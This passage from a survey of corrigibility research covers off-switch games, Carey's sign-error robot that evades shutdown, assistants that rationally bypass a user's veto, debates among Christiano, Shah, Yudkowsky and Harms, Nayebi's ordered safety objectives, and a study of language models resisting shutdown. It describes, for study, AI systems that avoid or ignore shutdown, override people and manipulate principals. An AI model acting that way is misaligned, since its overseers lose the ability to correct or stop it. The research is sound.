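Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which MIRI supported, built a small game in which a design error of this kind makes the off switch fail. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human prefers. Only the human knows the risky action's value, and the human recommends an action at each step.

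There is also a 10% chance that the robot's reward model, the formula that converts preferences into rewards, contains a sign error. A robot with this error believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about the human's preferences, but both values are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, the human loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch partway along the risky path does not help. The faulty robot ignores the instruction to shut down because it expects to gain more by carrying on, and nothing the human does can make it doubt the sign.

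Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown instruction. The human can now recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the point at which the human can shut it down, a faulty robot will do so, and the expected value is negative again.

Carey tried to patch this by changing the robot's rewards:

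- A large reward for shutting down brings the faulty robot to the switch, but it brings the working robot there too, so nobody gets any useful work and the game is worth 0.
- A simple form of utility indifference pays the robot for shutdown whatever it would have expected to earn by continuing from the switch. If the way round costs the robot slightly more, it goes to the switch, and the game is worth 0.9. If the way round earns it slightly more, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts, it avoids the switch.
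- Paying the robot exactly what it would earn by avoiding shutdown leaves it with no preference between its options. If ties go to the human, the robot defers whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and loses the autonomy that made it useful.

Carey chose the numbers, and with a small enough loss the game would be worth playing despite the fault. The numbers do not show how often real designers would make such an error, but they illustrate why the off-switch theorem gives no protection when one occurs, since the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are correct. Carey argues that an AI made corrigible by uncertainty alone would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which is too much to compute.

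An AI could also test its model before trusting it. Smitha Milli and colleagues propose that a robot follow orders for a trial period and keep following them if its model has predicted them badly. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and records both as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the worse action forever. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the rest of the system contains large errors. The robot would need a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a system could be described as an assistance game, so the proposal adds to Russell's framework rather than replacing it.

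### Failures without a programming error

An uncertain AI may also fail to defer when its programmers have made no mistake. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons. The first is that the AI may not value learning. The theorem that free information never hurts, which supports the umbrella example, applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will revise their probabilities correctly. Designers might prefer a cautious AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an AI can sometimes do better by its own standards if it avoids evidence that could mislead it. Correct revision is also intractable in general, so real machines will only approximate it. If an AI knows that it might update incorrectly, then however small the chance, it should refuse free information in some situations.

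Neth's other reason is that people send misleading signals. A robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking and obeying is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, it is worth

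$$40.5(1-\epsilon) - 0.5\epsilon = 40.5 - 41\epsilon,$$

and the robot books without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants.

The threshold is this low partly because a bad booking loses at most 10. The example also shows that learning from Alice is different from deferring to her, though the off-switch game treats them as one. At an error rate of 2%, the robot loses nothing by listening to Alice if it can still choose what to do afterwards, which is consistent with the theorem that free information is harmless. But Alice has no veto, because the robot would book the hotel even if she said no.

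A defender of Russell might reply that the robot is right to overrule an unreliable Alice. Neth accepts this if the robot's prior is reasonable. If its prior is strange, the same reasoning could lead it to carry out, without asking anyone, a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. Uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but now they have to specify the prior correctly instead. Neth's argument shows that deference is not guaranteed. It does not establish how often AIs would refuse to defer, although Neth sees no good reason to think that refusals would be extremely rare.

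Even a perfectly rational human with an honest assistant may not get a veto, if each knows something that the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-authored and which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, give the example of a user who wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

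| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the assistant always asks for permission but cannot say which code it has. A user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and should refuse. A user with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and should agree. The code then runs only in the bottom row, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

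The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which avoids the crash and its payoff of −5. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of strategies does as well. The best assistant therefore bypasses a rational user half the time, even though its goal is to maximize the user's exact payoffs.

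If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, it could always ask, and the code would run only where it worked, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. In general, an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But an advanced AI may know far more than it could explain, and closing only part of the information gap can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the whole number, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also prove that letting the assistant send more messages can make it defer less.

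The user's payoff in the game rises whenever the assistant avoids the switch. Garber and colleagues warn that this payoff may not capture everything the user cares about. If it doesn't, an assistant that bypasses the user to raise the payoff may be doing harm. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

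## Christiano and Shah on whether corrigibility needs its own design

Paul Christiano thinks an AI could accept shutdown simply because the person in charge wants it to shut down. Russell's robot, by contrast, accepts shutdown when it expects people to decide better than it would, and MIRI's indifferent agent accepts it because it loses nothing by shutting down. Christiano made his case in *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay with the same title as MIRI's paper. He uses the word very broadly, so his corrigible AI also helps its users understand what it is doing, clarify their own preferences, and acquire resources and keep control of them.

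### Shutting down because someone wants it

Christiano proposes act-based agents, which serve their user's short-term preferences, including preferences about how the agent behaves. Someone who asks a robot for coffee also wants it to stop when told to, admit to spills, and leave the kitchen door unlocked. A robot that serves all these preferences already has a reason to stop, so its designers don't need to add a correction term or make it uncertain about the value of coffee. If people are on average unhappy with how correctable such an agent is, it has by definition misread their short-term preferences.

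Christiano therefore exempts act-based agents from the argument that almost any agent will protect its goal from change. An act-based agent's user has preferences about whether it should resist change, and the agent serves those preferences along with the user's others.

In a later comment on preference uncertainty, Christiano contrasted corrigibility as a preference with corrigibility as a by-product of uncertainty about reward. The two differ once an AI is confident that its action is good. The robot in the off-switch game may then bypass a fallible human, but an act-based agent still stops, because it only has to work out whether the user wants it to stop, and a button press is good evidence that they do. An act-based agent would also be less obedient if its users wanted that. For example, the parents of the toddler in the driverless car would want the car to ignore the child's commands,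 and an act-based car serving them would do so. Christiano claims only that act-based agents will be corrigible if people want them to be.

Christiano argues that the uncertainty Russell proposes does not by itself make an AI corrigible once the AI has updated on all the evidence. Designers still need a procedure for learning values that gives the right answer with unlimited data, and many researchers took up corrigibility hoping to avoid that task. He also doubts that uncertainty addresses the worst failures, since an AI that killed everyone would hardly do so because it didn't know that people object to being killed.

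An AI that shares its user's long-term values might accept correction because it helps realize them. But if its version of those values differed slightly from the user's, the AI and the user would become adversaries. Christiano expects this to happen in assistance games too, because the AI's model of how people reveal their values will inevitably contain errors. He thinks learning narrower preferences could plausibly work well enough, since an AI doesn't need a very accurate model of a person to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to.

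One kind of act-based agent chooses actions by predicting how happy its overseer would say they were with each one. Christiano thinks that if such an agent were considering a plan because it would mislead the overseer, the agent could easily predict that the overseer would object. Yudkowsky suggests that this judgement only looks easy to humans. Christiano answers that recognizing deception in a described plan is objectively easier than devising it, so an AI clever enough to be dangerous should be able to recognize it.

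That answer mostly applies to situations like those in training. For situations unlike those, Christiano relies on adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a system fail and train it on them. He concedes that learned corrigibility cannot by itself protect against failures in the learning process.

### The broad basin

Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their preferences, so an agent with a slightly distorted goal will tend to pass the distortion on. But a corrigible agent with a slightly wrong idea of what its user wants would prefer to build successors that share the user's actual preferences, because even a rough idea of those preferences includes the user's wish to have errors fixed. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that designers who get close enough to it will end up with an AI that helps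 them get closer.

Christiano compares the usual picture of AI development to crossing a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine. The basin is important to his wider plan, iterated amplification, in which developers use AI systems to build more capable ones. The systems' values may drift at each stage, but systems that remain corrigible will try to correct the drift. He grants that some small changes would still push an agent out of the basin, and that his argument is informal.

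Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, challenged the argument with the example of an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception would almost never matter, so the AI looks more than 99.9% corrigible. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception.

Byrnes also described how an exception like this could arise. In the example, an AI that tends to adopt its supervisor's attitudes reads some psychology, realizes how much she loves her best friend, and begins to care about the friend too. It then resolves to help the supervisor unless she tries to hurt the friend.

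Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who worked at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, replied that any goal can drift in this way. An AI trained to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, modify itself to enjoy it, and end up working for no pay. He expects agents to get better at keeping their goals stable as they become more intelligent, and he applies the basin argument to agents that can already do this. He thinks that if such an agent has a definition of corrigibility that is 95% correct, it will help people reach the fully correct one.

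Byrnes answered that an AI might become dangerous before it learns to keep its goals stable. He agreed that Shah's claim is true for some definition of "95% corrigible" and thought finding that definition would be very useful. The definition can't just be how often the AI obeys, as the frogs show. The basin contains only errors that leave an AI willing to have them corrected, and neither Christiano nor Shah has shown that training would mostly produce such errors.

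### What Shah sees in assistance games

Shah defends more of Russell's framework than Christiano does, though he doesn't work on it. He calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want", meaning they describe a desirable AI without telling anyone how to build it. He expects that if designers specified the game correctly, the AI would ask people useful questions, avoid irreversible actions while unsure, and meanwhile do things that were good on any plausible view. All of this would follow from maximizing expected utility, which Shah takes as evidence that these kinds of corrigible behaviour are compatible with capable planning.

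He does not include shutdown among them. Shah agrees that an AI playing an assistance game would not let people switch it off, and he has written that most such agents would fail MIRI's shutdown requirement even early on. This doesn't trouble him if the game is specified correctly. He compares the AI to parents who care only about their toddler's interests, and who would not kill themselves because the toddler was furious and wished them dead.

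He also doesn't mind that the AI would eventually pursue a fixed goal, because it would take great care to find the right one. An AI with a billion years ahead of it loses only a millionth of that time by studying for a thousand years. It should therefore accept that delay to learn a single fact about human preferences if the fact has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything it does afterward.

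But to learn the right goal, the AI needs a good formula for $P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{utility function})$, the probability that people would behave as they do if a given utility function described what they want. Shah thinks some fairly simple formula would work well enough, but he doesn't claim that anyone knows it. Much of the original difficulty therefore remains in finding the formula. A small error in it might be catastrophic, although Shah wonders how easily an AI could overlook the abundant evidence that people don't want to be murdered. In a comment on michaelcohen's post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, he also accepted that uncertainty makes a difference only while the AI still has something to learn about the utility function.

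Shah works on other things mainly because he expects advanced AI to come from deep learning. Training searches for a program that performs well, and the intelligent reasoning happens in the program it finds. For an assistance game to make this program safe, the program itself would have to track its uncertainty about what people want. Many programs behave identically on the training examples, and only some of them track this uncertainty. AssistanceZero avoids part of the problem because its designers wrote the search procedure and the goal predictor as separate components, which developers of language models do not generally do.

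Shah, whose hope is similar to Christiano's, imagines training an AI until it is motivated to be corrigible. He thinks this may be feasible because corrigibility should be a relatively clear concept to an intelligent system.

### The case for a separate target

Yudkowsky uses "corrigibility" to mean whatever would stop an AI from wanting to kill its makers after they had built it slightly wrong. A wrongly specified assistance game cannot provide this. After a long exchange with Yudkowsky in 2021, Shah concluded that they might want similar behaviour for different reasons. Shah had in mind an AI that homes in on a good goal, while Yudkowsky was concerned with surviving an AI that homes in on a bad one.

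Yudkowsky also thinks that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with the reasoning that makes plans succeed. Soares illustrated this with an AI that has to send a laser beam across a room. It must keep fog from scattering the beam, and the same reasoning leads it to stop people from filling the room with fog. As further evidence, Yudkowsky cites MIRI's failure to find a utility function that would make an AI accept shutdown. He predicts that if developers train an AI on tasks too easy to be dangerous, its planning ability will carry over to harder tasks but its corrigibility will not.

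Shah sees no strong reason to expect that corrigibility will carry over, or that it won't. He asked whether Yudkowsky would say that a person with greatly enhanced intelligence could not plan to help an alien civilization while remaining open to the aliens' corrections, which seemed unlikely to him. He also objected that MIRI imposes corrigibility from outside on a system that has some other goal, when corrigibility could be the goal. But he finds it plausible that accepting shutdown in particular is anti-natural.

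Yudkowsky adds that people shouldn't rely on a principle of corrigibility unless it is simple enough to formalize and check, because an AI that seemed corrigible while weak might interpret the principle in some extreme way once it was smarter. Christiano replies that the AI would learn corrigible habits of reasoning from people who supervised its individual steps, rather than hold corrigibility as a principle it could reconsider. He gives roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that is important for analysing AI systems.

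Max Harms, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2024 that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. His ideal agent regards itself as a flawed tool and tries to give its principal, the person or group it answers to, the power to find and fix its flaws. Harms thinks this goal is much simpler than human values, so training is more likely to instil it. He also thinks that, unlike most goals, it won't lead an agent to resist having its goal changed. An AI that wants 60% paperclips and 40% staples will keep wanting both, but a largely corrigible AI will let its principal make it more corrigible. Harms would train such an AI on examples of corrigible behaviour, move it slowly into unfamiliar situations, and retrain it whenever it failed, before gradually making it more intelligent.

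Harms, who posts as Raelifin, thinks Christiano is wrong to expect corrigibility to emerge by itself in systems trained to satisfy people's local preferences. He regards obedience as a consequence of corrigibility, and warns that developers who train only for doing what people mean may get an agent that subtly manipulates its principal while obeying. Instructions leave much unspecified, including what an agent should think about when it isn't busy with a task. A corrigible agent would use that time to look for ways to empower its principal.

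By Christiano's definition, a manipulative agent has misread its user, who doesn't want to be manipulated. But the definition describes an agent whose training has succeeded, and Harms worries about what training will produce. People who reward an agent for behaviour they approve of will also reward any manipulation they fail to notice. Christiano's reply therefore has to depend on his claim that deception is easier to recognize than to devise.

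Harms's agent would build a bioweapon if its principal insisted, after repeatedly checking that the principal understood the consequences, so its safety depends heavily on who the principal is. Only a largely corrigible AI would be in the basin, since a slightly corrigible one might remove its corrigibility to protect its other goals. Harms does not know whether the basin's pull would outweigh the anti-natural tendency that Yudkowsky describes. He later reported that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically had "failed catastrophically."

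### Five objectives in strict order

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, designs corrigibility separately but keeps the task as a goal. Nayebi (2026), in a version of the work for an AAAI workshop, describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than the whole of human value. The assistant in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* plays a version of the off-switch game in which it can also send messages, and it has five objectives:

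| Objective, from first to last | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the predicted chance that the switch works stays the same, less if it changes |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Caution | 0 if the assistant's move leaves the prospects of a set of other goals unchanged, less otherwise |
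| The task | The value of the outcome, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The assistant multiplies each score by a weight and maximizes the total. Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure of deference. Suppose $B$ is 10 and the weights, in order, are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. By waiting instead of acting at once, the assistant gains 2 × 43 = 86 on deference. Access to the switch can't favour acting, because an assistant that acts at once disables the switch. Acting could gain at most 2 × 22 on truthfulness, 21 on caution and 2 × 10 on the task, a total of 85, so the assistant waits.

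This result doesn't depend on preference uncertainty. The assistant earns its point for waiting even if it is certain that its action is good and knows that the human often makes mistakes. In the file-deletion example from Garber and colleagues, it would ask before running either the legacy or the modern code. If it couldn't tell the user which code it had, the expected payoff would fall from 1.75 to 1. The user would always have a veto, but there would be crashes and missed deletions.

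Nayebi's proof assumes that the value of the task has a known limit and that designers can score each objective correctly. It does not show that the assistant will do any good, since an assistant that always asks will still cause harm if a careless person says yes. To guarantee that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human presses the off switch whenever the available evidence favours shutdown, and that shutting down is not harmful on average.

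Nayebi extends the result to many steps and to scores that the assistant has learned imperfectly, but the conditions in the 2025 version are very restrictive. Let $\gamma$ be the weight the assistant gives to a reward one step ahead, relative to the same reward now, and let $M$ be the sum of the five weights, with the last multiplied by $B$. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed

$$\frac{2M\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

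The margin for caution is always smaller than the weight on caution. $M$ is more than four times that weight, because it also includes three larger weights. So the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which would make the assistant extremely short-sighted. The bound on the probability of failure also includes a factor that grows with the number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.1$, this factor exceeds a billion after ten steps, so the bound is useful only if the assistant's errors are tiny.

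The extended theorem also assumes that every agent the assistant creates inherits the five objectives unchanged, so it takes MIRI's fourth desideratum for granted. Nayebi proves that if an attacker overwrites the objectives, no general procedure can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, though people can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

Tests of current language models do little to settle which approach is right, because developers used neither Russell's nor MIRI's method to train the models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven models during coding tasks with shutdown requests that the models could verify. Most complied almost every time, though one ignored or refused more than a tenth of the requests on one benchmark. Several resisted much more often when they could not verify a request. Most of these resistance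 rates are far below those that Schlatter and colleagues found in their three most resistant models.
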